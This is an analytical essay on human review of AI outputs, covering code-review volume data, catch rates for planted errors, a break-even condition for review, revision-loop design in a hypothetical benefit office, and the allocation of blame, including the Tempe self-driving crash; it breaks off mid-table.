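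Judges in Kentucky also resisted their software, though less usefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's (2018) finding that they adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. This was good revision only if the judges departed from the tool mainly where it was wrong. If they departed from it everywhere, their overrides resembled those in Office C.

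### Code review when the work doubles

Software companies keep unusually good records of human revision. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

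After ten months, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which roughly doubled each reviewer's workload. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

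The figures for individual reviewers are more revealing. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after, and silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fixed amount of attention to give, and waved through whatever exceeded it. (Some silent approvals must have followed a careful reading, since good code needs no comment.)

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if reviewers were letting more faults through. Automated reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught what people missed, or the AI's code may have been good. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A program can become harder to maintain for years before anyone has to reverse a change, and as the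 total number of pull requests grows, the same number of reversals makes up a smaller share.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as written by AI were no less likely to get a human review. After June 2025, the AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to completion. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that reviewers trusted AI more than their colleagues. The decline in review came from the total volume and affected both AI-written and human-written code.

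Evidence from other companies is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few very productive AI users probably account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no such difference. An analysis of conversations covers only code that somebody discussed, so it can show more scrutiny per review even when many pull requests get none.

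Numbers like these cannot show what reviewers do when they have too much to read. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use programming agents, in July and August 2025. Few of them ever watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they relied on four shortcuts:

- If the agent's plan looked good, they assumed that it had followed the plan.
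- If the code passed its tests, they took it to be correct, sometimes when the agent had written the tests as well.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's own summary for anything odd.
- On unfamiliar ground they trusted the agent.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because reviewers check less carefully where they know least. One developer released a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, which is reasonable only if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

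The developers checked more carefully when more was at stake. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another, whose colleagues depended on knowing exactly how the code worked, read and approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but necessary shortcuts can still be unreliable, and interviews cannot establish how many errors the developers missed. All 17 developers were enthusiastic users, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. The caseworker may have used a similar shortcut in March if she took a well-written letter as a sign that the sum in it was right.

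### Where laboratory and field findings clash

In the experiments with planted errors, reviewers missed most of them. The catch rate was 13.6% for the testers, 25% to 35% for the physicians answering messages, and 20% to 46% for the radiologists. Field studies can rarely measure a catch rate, but their findings on effort match those from the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. The Polish clerks faced extra work too, because they had to justify a change.

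Studies differ on whether reviewers tend to accept too much or too little of a system's output. Radiologists and physicians accepted too much, while recruiters and lenders accepted too little, at least judged by their own earnings. The Allegheny screeners disagreed with the software more often when it was wrong, as reviewers should. A general tendency to trust or distrust machines cannot explain all of these results.

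What reviewers know beyond the system's input better explains how often they catch wrong outputs. Gaudeul and colleagues gave their AI models only characteristics that the professionals could also see. A recruiter who overrode the advice therefore had no information about the applicant that the model lacked, and her overrides mostly cost her money. By contrast, the Allegheny screeners had the caller's account, and the clinicians who corrected speech-recognition notes had been present at the events described. This explanation also fits the meta-analysis, in which people helped where they were already better judges than the AI.

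Outside information cannot explain the testers' result, because the danger was visible in the command itself. Workload and the rarity of errors are more likely causes. The vendor planted one bad command in a session full of harmless ones, whereas 12 of the 40 suggestions shown to the radiologists and 4 of the 18 drafts shown to the physicians contained errors. The test with the rarest error had the lowest catch rate, and people probably look less hard for something they almost never find. But three studies that also differ in tasks and participants are thin support for that.

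If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, the laboratory figures may overstate how many they catch in offices with good software. Users soon have reason to doubt a model that is wrong in 30% of cases, but a caseworker using one that is wrong in 1% sees about 99 correct drafts for each faulty one.

Reviewers at work, unlike participants in an hour-long experiment, can learn where a system tends to fail, but only if someone tells them how their decisions turned out. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no such feedback and could not judge the AI's performance or their own. The caseworker in the benefit office is in a similar position, since she hears that she missed an error only if the claimant appeals. She also works from the same form and bank statements as the model and has a share of 3,000 claims a month to get through.

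## How a revision loop is designed

In a revision loop, an office records what its reviewers do with a system's outputs and uses those records to change the system, its rules or its later reviews. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Office C would not meet this standard, because its caseworkers spoiled correct drafts more often than they fixed wrong ones. An office should therefore work out whether review would help before designing the rest of the loop.

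### The break-even condition

The answer depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (p), the catch rate (c) and the false-correction rate (f). Reviewers remove errors from a share p × c of all outputs and add errors to a share (1 − p) × f. If every error costs the same, review helps only when

p × c > (1 − p) × f

Suppose the benefit office's model writes 10,000 drafts and 3% of them are wrong. The caseworkers catch 30% of the wrong drafts and introduce errors into 2% of the right ones. They remove 90 errors and add 194, so the office sends out 404 wrong decisions instead of 300. The 2% rate adds so many errors because there are 32 right drafts for every wrong one. To break even, the caseworkers would have to catch about 65% of the errors, more than reviewers caught in any of the tests with planted errors.

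If the office sends only 1,000 drafts to review, and these contain half of all the errors, the caseworkers see 150 wrong drafts and 850 right ones. They remove 45 errors and add 17, so review now reduces the total by 28.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to review. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It measures separately how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she calls an output wrong. In this model, each draft arouses some suspicion in the caseworker, more on average if the draft is wrong, and she changes every draft for which her suspicion exceeds a certain threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong drafts, which is the usual assumption, the shares of right and wrong drafts she changes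 at one threshold determine the shares she would change at any other.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong decisions sent out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | – | – | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Caseworkers review all 10,000 drafts | 30% | 2% | 90 | 194 | 404 |
| The same, but a manager tells them to catch more | 65% | 12.6% | 195 | 1,222 | 1,327 |
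| The same, but they change a draft only when very sure | 10% | 0.25% | 30 | 24 | 294 |
| Caseworkers review the 1,000 riskiest drafts | 30% | 2% | 45 | 17 | 272 |

Telling the caseworkers to be more critical is the worst option, because it makes them readier to change drafts but no better at judging which ones are wrong. The office would do better to make wrong drafts easier to recognise, for example by listing the payments the model counted as income next to the bank statements.

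These figures are based on four assumptions: caseworkers check risky and ordinary drafts equally well, every corrected draft ends up right, caseworkers' time costs nothing, and all errors are equally bad. Reviewing all 10,000 drafts would be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as an added one. A difference that large is plausible if the missed errors are refusals that make people lose their homes and the added ones are small overpayments, but a caseworker can also turn a correct award into a wrong refusal.

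The calculation also requires agreement on what counts as an error, and people often disagree about this in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites an example from Langer and colleagues in which a system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer may still judge the process fair.

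### Which outputs go to a reviewer

The condition also applies to a single draft. At a catch rate of 30% and a false-correction rate of 2%, a draft is worth reviewing only if its chance of being wrong exceeds f ÷ (c + f), which is 6.25%, or one in 16. The average draft has a 3% chance of being wrong, while the 1,000 risky drafts have a 15% chance. If the office picked 1,000 drafts at random, it would remove about 9 errors and add about 19, so the benefit depends entirely on selecting the risky drafts.

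People who check outputs also seem to prefer being selective. In a study for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's typical mistakes or focused on borderline grades. This is unsurprising given the time limit, and a more satisfying way of working may not catch more errors. Some participants also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which probably needed checking least.

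Software can help choose which outputs a person should check. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that highlights possibly unfair outputs, and suggests that experienced users might learn to predict where they will occur. The benefit office could start with something simpler and flag every claim with a large one-off payment. The model's confidence score is a less reliable guide. If the model was instructed to treat every incoming payment as income, the cleaner's refusal might well have a high score. Sterz and colleagues also report that showing reviewers such scores has had inconsistent benefits.

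However good the selection is, nobody reviews the other 9,000 drafts, which in this example still contain 150 errors. If an experienced colleague rechecked a random 300 of these drafts, she would expect to find about five errors, and anything those errors had in common could become a new criterion for review.

The law may also limit how selective an office can be about human review. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a caseworker may need to assess every refusal. The office can still reserve full recalculation for flagged claims and let her change the rest only when she can point to a document that contradicts the draft. This should keep false corrections rare without making her review a formality.

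### Judging first, and reading twice

The software can hide the draft until the caseworker has entered her own figure for the claimant's income, so that she doesn't anchor on the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion, including one in which they give their own answer first. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people disliked the most effective ones.

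Judging first also takes longer, since the caseworker has to do the calculation the model was supposed to do for her, so it makes most sense for flagged claims. It also gives the office a record of what she concluded before she saw the draft, which it cannot get any other way.

A second reader is more useful for confirming changes than for proposing more of them. Suppose two caseworkers each read all 10,000 drafts and their mistakes are independent. If either can change a draft alone, they remove 153 errors but add 384. If both must agree to a change, they remove 27 and add 4. Confirming changes also takes less reading, because the second caseworker needs to read only the 284 drafts that the first wants to change.

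The drawback is that a caseworker then needs a colleague's consent to disagree with the model but not to agree with it. A similar hurdle deterred the Polish job-centre clerks. To make a second reading feel less like a penalty for disagreeing, the office could also send the second reader an equal number of accepted drafts. She should reach her own view before seeing the first caseworker's decision, so that the two readings are independent.

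### Planted errors and limits on workload

The software can measure a caseworker's attention directly by putting a wrong draft in her queue and intercepting the letter if she signs it. The office should tell staff that it does this, but not when. The log has to mark the draft as planted, in a field the caseworker cannot see, so that nobody later mistakes it for a real decision. Errors from past appeals work well for this, because invented ones are likely to be too obvious.

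A small number of planted errors is not enough to measure one person's catch rate precisely. If a caseworker catches 6 out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. If a whole team catches 30 out of 100, the range narrows to 21–40%, which is precise enough to decide what to review but gives no basis for ranking individuals.

Planting errors may also change how people work. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that frequency mainly affects how readily people report a target, not how well they can see it. Planting many errors could therefore raise an office's false-correction rate along with its catch rate, so the office needs to measure both.

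The findings on code review do not show how many rent claims a caseworker can safely review per day, but the benefit office could find its own limit by planting similar errors in drafts early and late in the day, in both quiet and busy weeks. If caseworkers caught noticeably fewer errors after their 30th draft, the office would need five caseworkers to handle 150 claims a day. When one is ill, the extra claims should wait, or the office should release low-risk awards without review. If the other four shared the extra claims, each would exceed the limit and miss more errors, and the staff shortage would be harder to see.

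*Design Considerations* applies a model from research on other jobs, in which good work is stimulating, lets people use and develop their skills, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. A daily limit on volume addresses only the last of these and leaves the work just as monotonous. The office could also let each caseworker decide a few claims a day without a draft, which would vary the work, keep her in practice and produce decisions to compare with the AI model's.

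### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting information about it. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but can accept one without giving a reason. They also have longer to change their minds about a rejection than about an acceptance.

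Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls these features "design nudges" that discourage proper scrutiny. In a statement the group published, lawyers for some of the people affected add that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons, and that the Home Office uses the tool in decisions about people in immigration detention.

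The Home Office, as quoted by the ICO, says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff can accept or reject them, and that there are no targets for either. The absence of targets removes one kind of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work, which can make people correct fewer errors. The documents describe how the tool works, so they cannot show how many more recommendations officials would have rejected if rejecting took no more work than accepting.

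The break-even condition offers some support for the Home Office's design, because unnecessary changes do harm and officials may make fewer of them if they have to write down a reason. But the requirement also deters justified rejections. Because it applies only to rejections, a court or appeal panel has no explanation for the recommendations that officials accepted, which are the ones most likely to lead to detention.

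A revision loop would be better if confirming a decision took about as much effort as changing it. Before signing a refusal, a caseworker in a benefit office could list the payments that make up the claimant's income and the document that shows each one. The list is hard to write without opening the bank statements, whereas a box marked "income checked" takes one click. At two minutes for each of the office's 600 monthly refusals, the lists would take 20 hours a month.

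### How much a reviewer can change

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised maths test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect statistical model. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even by as little as two percentile points, and they forecast more accurately as a result.

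This finding supports letting caseworkers edit drafts, because people who cannot change anything may abandon a useful system. But the participants did better because the model usually forecast better than they did. When a draft is wrong, a little freedom to edit could do harm, because a caseworker who has deleted an insulting sentence may feel that she has done her part and sign the letter with the wrong sum still in it. A limit on changes that works for forecasts would also prevent her from correcting the cleaner's income from 1,550 to 1,150 euros.

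Sterz and colleagues mention research in which people working with a system made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from a set of answers it proposed. This can only work if the set usually contains the right answer. The Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, used when reviewing whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags, gives reviewers very little choice. Privacy International reports that they can only accept or reject a recommendation, which is typically to continue the tag or switch to a tracking device that the person carries. A reviewer who concludes that someone should not be under GPS tracking at all may have no way to record that.

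### Recording a revision

For each revision, the office should record which documents the caseworker opened, how long she took, what she changed and what reason she gave. If the software sometimes hides the draft at first, the office should also record whether she had seen it before she decided.

These details are most useful in combination. Nine minutes of review prove little, but an auditor could search for refusals that someone signed within 30 seconds without opening a bank statement, and have a colleague decide those claims again. Comparing caseworkers can also help, provided the software assigns claims at random. Suppose five caseworkers each receive 600 drafts a month, and four of them change about 12 each. If the fifth changes only one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. She may be approving drafts unread, or the others may be making unnecessary changes, so someone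 has to check a sample of the claims before drawing a conclusion.

The obvious objection is that this is surveillance. The office would be timing its staff to the second and recording every document they open, and managers could easily use the figures for other purposes. Figures also lose their value once they become targets. If a manager demanded eight minutes per claim, caseworkers would leave files open for eight minutes while doing other things. Monitoring could even make caseworkers more deferential if the office questioned every override that turned out to be wrong but never questioned an approval.

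Part of the answer is to use the records to choose claims for a second decision, and to keep them out of pay and performance reviews. A manager would look at one caseworker's records only after second decisions revealed a problem, and the office would delete the timings after the appeal deadline. Staff have little reason to trust these limits unless they can check them, so the log should also record each time a manager opens their data. Some caseworkers will still reasonably dislike the arrangement, but without a record of how they work, the office could not tell a careful caseworker from one who signs everything.

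### How revisions change the system

A correction helps only one person if it stays in one file. The Home Office made this mistake with a border watchlist, which the ICO does not describe as AI. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, a dedicated team used to correct wrong records in real time. In October 2024 the Home Office switched to a new system, Helios, in which staff had to report errors to whoever owned the original data. The Home Office gave staff no dedicated way to report errors and told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record concerned.

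In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. Staff got a temporary reporting system only in October 2025. By March 2026 they had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and around 5,000 incorrect records had been removed from the system. Meanwhile, incorrect records had led officers to detain people at the border for unnecessary checks.

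An encoded norm is usually the quickest thing to change in the benefit office. If caseworkers keep removing returned deposits from claimants' income, the office can write that exception into its income rules, and every later calculation will follow it. Someone with authority over benefit policy should approve the change, because caseworkers can share a misreading of the law. The office may not need to change the software. The systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe includes changes to the task, the people and the organisation, so the office could instead add a question about one-off payments to the claim form.

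Thresholds are just as easy to change, but the effect is harder to predict. Suppose the office flags claims with a single payment above 1,000 euros and lowers the limit to 500 after a caseworker finds a smaller deposit. If this sends another 1,000 drafts to review and only 10 of them are wrong, the caseworkers will correct 3 of those errors and introduce 20 new ones. The office should test the new limit on old claims first.

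Revisions are most dangerous when they are used as training data. If the software company treats every signed letter as a correct example, the cleaner's refusal letter will teach the next model to leave out the accusation but keep counting deposits as income. The caseworker's signature applies to the whole letter, including the part she never checked. In the first example, where caseworkers reviewed all 10,000 drafts, 300 were wrong before the review and 404 were wrong after it, so the company would get worse training examples from the signed letters than from the original drafts.

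The error can then reinforce itself. Suppose 100 drafts wrongly count a deposit as income and the caseworkers, who tend to defer to the model, correct 30. The other 70 now look like human decisions to count deposits as income. A model trained on all 100 letters will probably make the mistake more consistently, and caseworkers who see it in every draft may come to regard it as the rule. They will then correct it less often, and the falling override rate will look like an improvement. If the office also uses past overrides to decide which claims need review, it may stop sending deposit cases for review.

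To avoid this, the company should train only on decisions that a caseworker made before seeing the draft or that a second person confirmed independently. It also needs a separate test set of claims that people decided from the documents alone, which it never uses for training. Successful appeals are useful additions, but they are a skewed sample because people don't appeal against payments they should not have received.

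Financial regulators have begun to address the same weakness. In October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice but creates no new rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists clearly defined human oversight and triggers for escalation among the features of firms that use AI responsibly. The regulator also found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged, and adding controls afterwards left gaps in accountability.

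Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that when people keep having to step in, firms should consider changing the model or the way they use it, and should not rely too heavily on a person to prevent bad outcomes. The FCA also recommends stronger contractual rights to notice of model updates. The benefit office would need that notice because, when the company replaced the model in June, the office's estimates of p, c and f still described the old one. It would have had to measure them again before deciding which drafts to review.

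## Who answers for an error that a reviewer approved

The panel's last question in October is who answers for the wrong refusal. The benefit office could point to the caseworker's signature and argue as follows:

1. The caseworker had the power to change the draft.
2. She approved it.
3. Anyone who approves an output that they have the power to change is responsible for the errors in it.

It follows from these three premises that she is responsible for the 1,550 euros. The argument is reasonable, since a signature would be pointless if it committed nobody to anything, but all three premises need qualifying.

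### Power, approval and blame

The caseworker was formally allowed to change anything in the letter. An article in the trade publication FedScoop points out that a reviewer can technically satisfy a requirement for human involvement and still lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. If five caseworkers share 3,000 claims over 20 working days, each has about 14 minutes per claim in a seven-hour day. Checking the cleaner's income takes about five minutes, so the caseworker probably had time. With twice as many claims, she might not have. Her authority was also limited to this letter, because she could not change the model's instructions for treating deposits.

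What the reviewer approved depends on what the office had asked her to check. If her supervisor had told the team to leave calculations to the software, she approved the wording and trusted the software's sum, as her employer wanted. If the manual told her to confirm the income, she also vouched for the sum by signing.

The third premise is the weakest. A pharmacist who hands over tablets from a sealed, mislabelled box had the power to withhold them, but few people would blame her, because she could not have known. A more defensible premise is that someone who approves an output is to blame for missing an error if it was her job to look for it and she had a fair chance of finding it. The deposit was visible in the bank statements, so the caseworker may well deserve some blame under this premise. But she would deserve it for failing to check, not for making the error, and her failure does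 not excuse anyone else.

The reviewer who signed the refusal is responsible for it if "responsible" means only that she can be asked to explain herself, which anyone who signs a refusal should expect. It does not follow that she deserves the blame or should pay for the loss.

The office's managers can also predict roughly how many wrong drafts will go out, which no caseworker can learn from reviewing a single draft. If 3% of drafts are wrong and the caseworkers catch 30% of those, as in the break-even example, 63 wrong drafts go out each month. Each looks like a lapse by whoever signed it, but disciplining one caseworker would hardly change the number.

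### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure that she could only partly control, which protects the technology's reputation. The crumple zone of a car similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Newspapers nevertheless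 blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

In 2009 an Air France flight from Brazil crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

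Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the fault was attributed to the manufacturer's software. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before investigators have examined the system.

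These few famous accidents are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. Elish also accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made serious mistakes. Judging how much of the blame is misplaced is difficult and requires detailed records of both the operator and the system.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. It was the country's first death involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log and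 a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian at 44 mph and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Reclassifies her several times, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
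| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Steers left |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not programmed it to account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks. They had added the one-second pause to avoid hard braking after false alarms and to let the operator take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

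The other records are strong evidence against the operator. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

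Under the revised premise, then, the operator was to blame: watching the road was her job, and she had a fair chance of seeing the pedestrian. Elish, who wrote before the final report, had still treated the tablet as a possible explanation. But the investigation also found serious failings at Uber:

- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.
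- Its system switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
- The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.
- Managers rarely watched the videos of operators, although they had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures as these become rarer. Uber could therefore have foreseen that some operators would stop paying attention.

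Uber's records were much more complete for the operator than for her managers. The company could show where she had been looking throughout the trip, but not how often managers had checked the videos, because it recorded a check only when they found an infraction.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Tempe case shows how unevenly the consequences can fall when an operator and a company are both at fault, but her guilty plea makes it a poor example of an innocent operator.

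### Evidence before adoption

Green (2021) thinks the problem starts earlier, when a government decides that human oversight makes an algorithm acceptable. He surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably provide it. The requirement reassures the public without fixing the algorithm. Agencies can then adopt flawed tools more easily, and when something goes wrong, they and their suppliers can avoid accountability because a person was supposed to be in charge.

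The evidence for the first step is good, since reviewers in most tests with planted errors missed more than half of them. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test. Testing it requires knowing whether the agencies would have rejected the tools without those rules, and an agency under pressure to cut costs might have bought them anyway.

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic public review and approval of this justification.

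In the benefit office, managers would have had to test their caseworkers with planted errors before buying the system, and then tell the city council to expect about 63 wrong decisions a month. The councillors would also need the error rate of the old procedure. If caseworkers without a model had made 100 wrong decisions a month, the new arrangement would be an improvement. The councillors would have to repeat the review whenever the company replaced the model.

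Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes a related complaint that content moderators at social networks carry responsibility for decisions but have little power over how the system works. He wants the executives and engineers who design the review process to take that responsibility instead. He goes too far when he argues that with enough staff to review every decision faithfully, nobody would need the automation, because checking work is often quicker than doing it. A caseworker might need half an hour to decide a claim and write the letter, but only ten minutes to check both properly.

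### Naming the reviewer's role

A low catch rate is a strong objection to human review if catching errors is its only purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine kinds of role a person can have in an algorithmic decision. The examples from the benefit office are invented.

| Role | What the caseworker might do |
| --- | --- |
| Corrective | Fix a wrong sum, allow for unusual circumstances or counter a bias |
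| Resilience | Keep claims moving, or stop the system, when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and not only as a file |
| Accountability | Be the person whom others can hold liable or censure |
| Stand-in | Show by her presence that the office has kept a human involved |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
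| "Warm body" | Keep a job that automation would otherwise remove |
| Interface | Help the claimant deal with the system |

A caseworker who misses most calculation errors may still be good at explaining a refusal to an upset claimant. But her roles can conflict, since slowing the process for closer review delays the claims she is also supposed to clear. If the office makes her accountable for errors without giving her the means to correct them, it deliberately creates a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for failures she could not prevent.

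Crootof and colleagues agree with Green that regulators often add people to algorithmic systems carelessly. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to compensate, as if the strengths of the two would simply combine. They take no joint position on whether people or machines should decide, partly because Crootof and her colleagues disagree with one another. They advise regulators to state what the person is there for and to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

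This also helps with the argument from the signature. If the office's rules require the caseworker to correct the income calculation, she should answer for failing to do so. If they require her only to explain decisions to claimants, the office needs someone else to check the calculation. But a job description doesn't show that anyone can do the job, so Green's demand for evidence applies to each role the office relies on.

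### How much the system asks of a person

The caseworker's share of a decision also depends on how the software involves her. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the ways software can do this using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a computer that can put questions to an outside source, in this case a person, and use the answers.

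- **Monitoring only.** The system decides every claim by itself while the caseworker watches. It corresponds to a total function, which produces an output for every input without asking anybody.
- **One action at the end.** The system prepares the claim and asks a single question, such as whether to send the letter. Her answer is the result. This is a many-one reduction.
- **Repeated interaction.** The system can ask several questions and use each answer to decide what to do next, which makes it a Turing reduction.

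The March review resembled the second arrangement, although the caseworker could also edit the text. Under the third, the software might have asked her whether the 1,200 euros was income and then recalculated the average. That question would have directed her attention to the payment that mattered, and a wrong answer would have been much more clearly her own mistake.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the law should distinguish between such arrangements when it assigns responsibility, so that people do not become scapegoats for failures outside their control. They also find an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the system technically. One possible reason, in the benefit office, is that the more often the caseworker gives the software input, the more of the decision is hers, but the harder the result is to explain, because it depends on a series of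 human judgements that nobody can calculate.

### The tracing condition

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test for the whole chain of people in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using a system who can understand two things: what the system is capable of and how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects. (A separate "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts.)

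The benefit office might fail this test even though many capable people worked on its system, because the required understanding may be split between them. The caseworker knows that claimants may blame her for a refusal, but she may have no way of knowing that the model's instructions treat every incoming payment as income. An engineer at the software company knows the instructions but may think of the model as a drafting aid whose output somebody else checks.

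The office could close the gap by appointing an owner for the system, who receives the test results and accepts in writing that she answers for its effects. She must also have the authority to suspend the system, which the tracing condition does not state explicitly. Without that authority, she would take the blame for harm she could not stop. An office setting up a system can use the condition to check whether anyone is in a position to answer for it, but the condition does not settle how to divide the blame among several such people.

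### Three ways to allocate responsibility

The panel can overturn the refusal without deciding who answers for the error, but somebody has to pay for it and prevent the next one. That decision also affects what people write down, since they know others may later use the records against them.

| Who answers | What people have reason to record | What people have reason to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
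| The caseworker | She records the documents she opened and her supervisor's instructions; the office records her signature and training | She leaves out doubts and shortcuts; the office leaves out workload and pressure to close claims |
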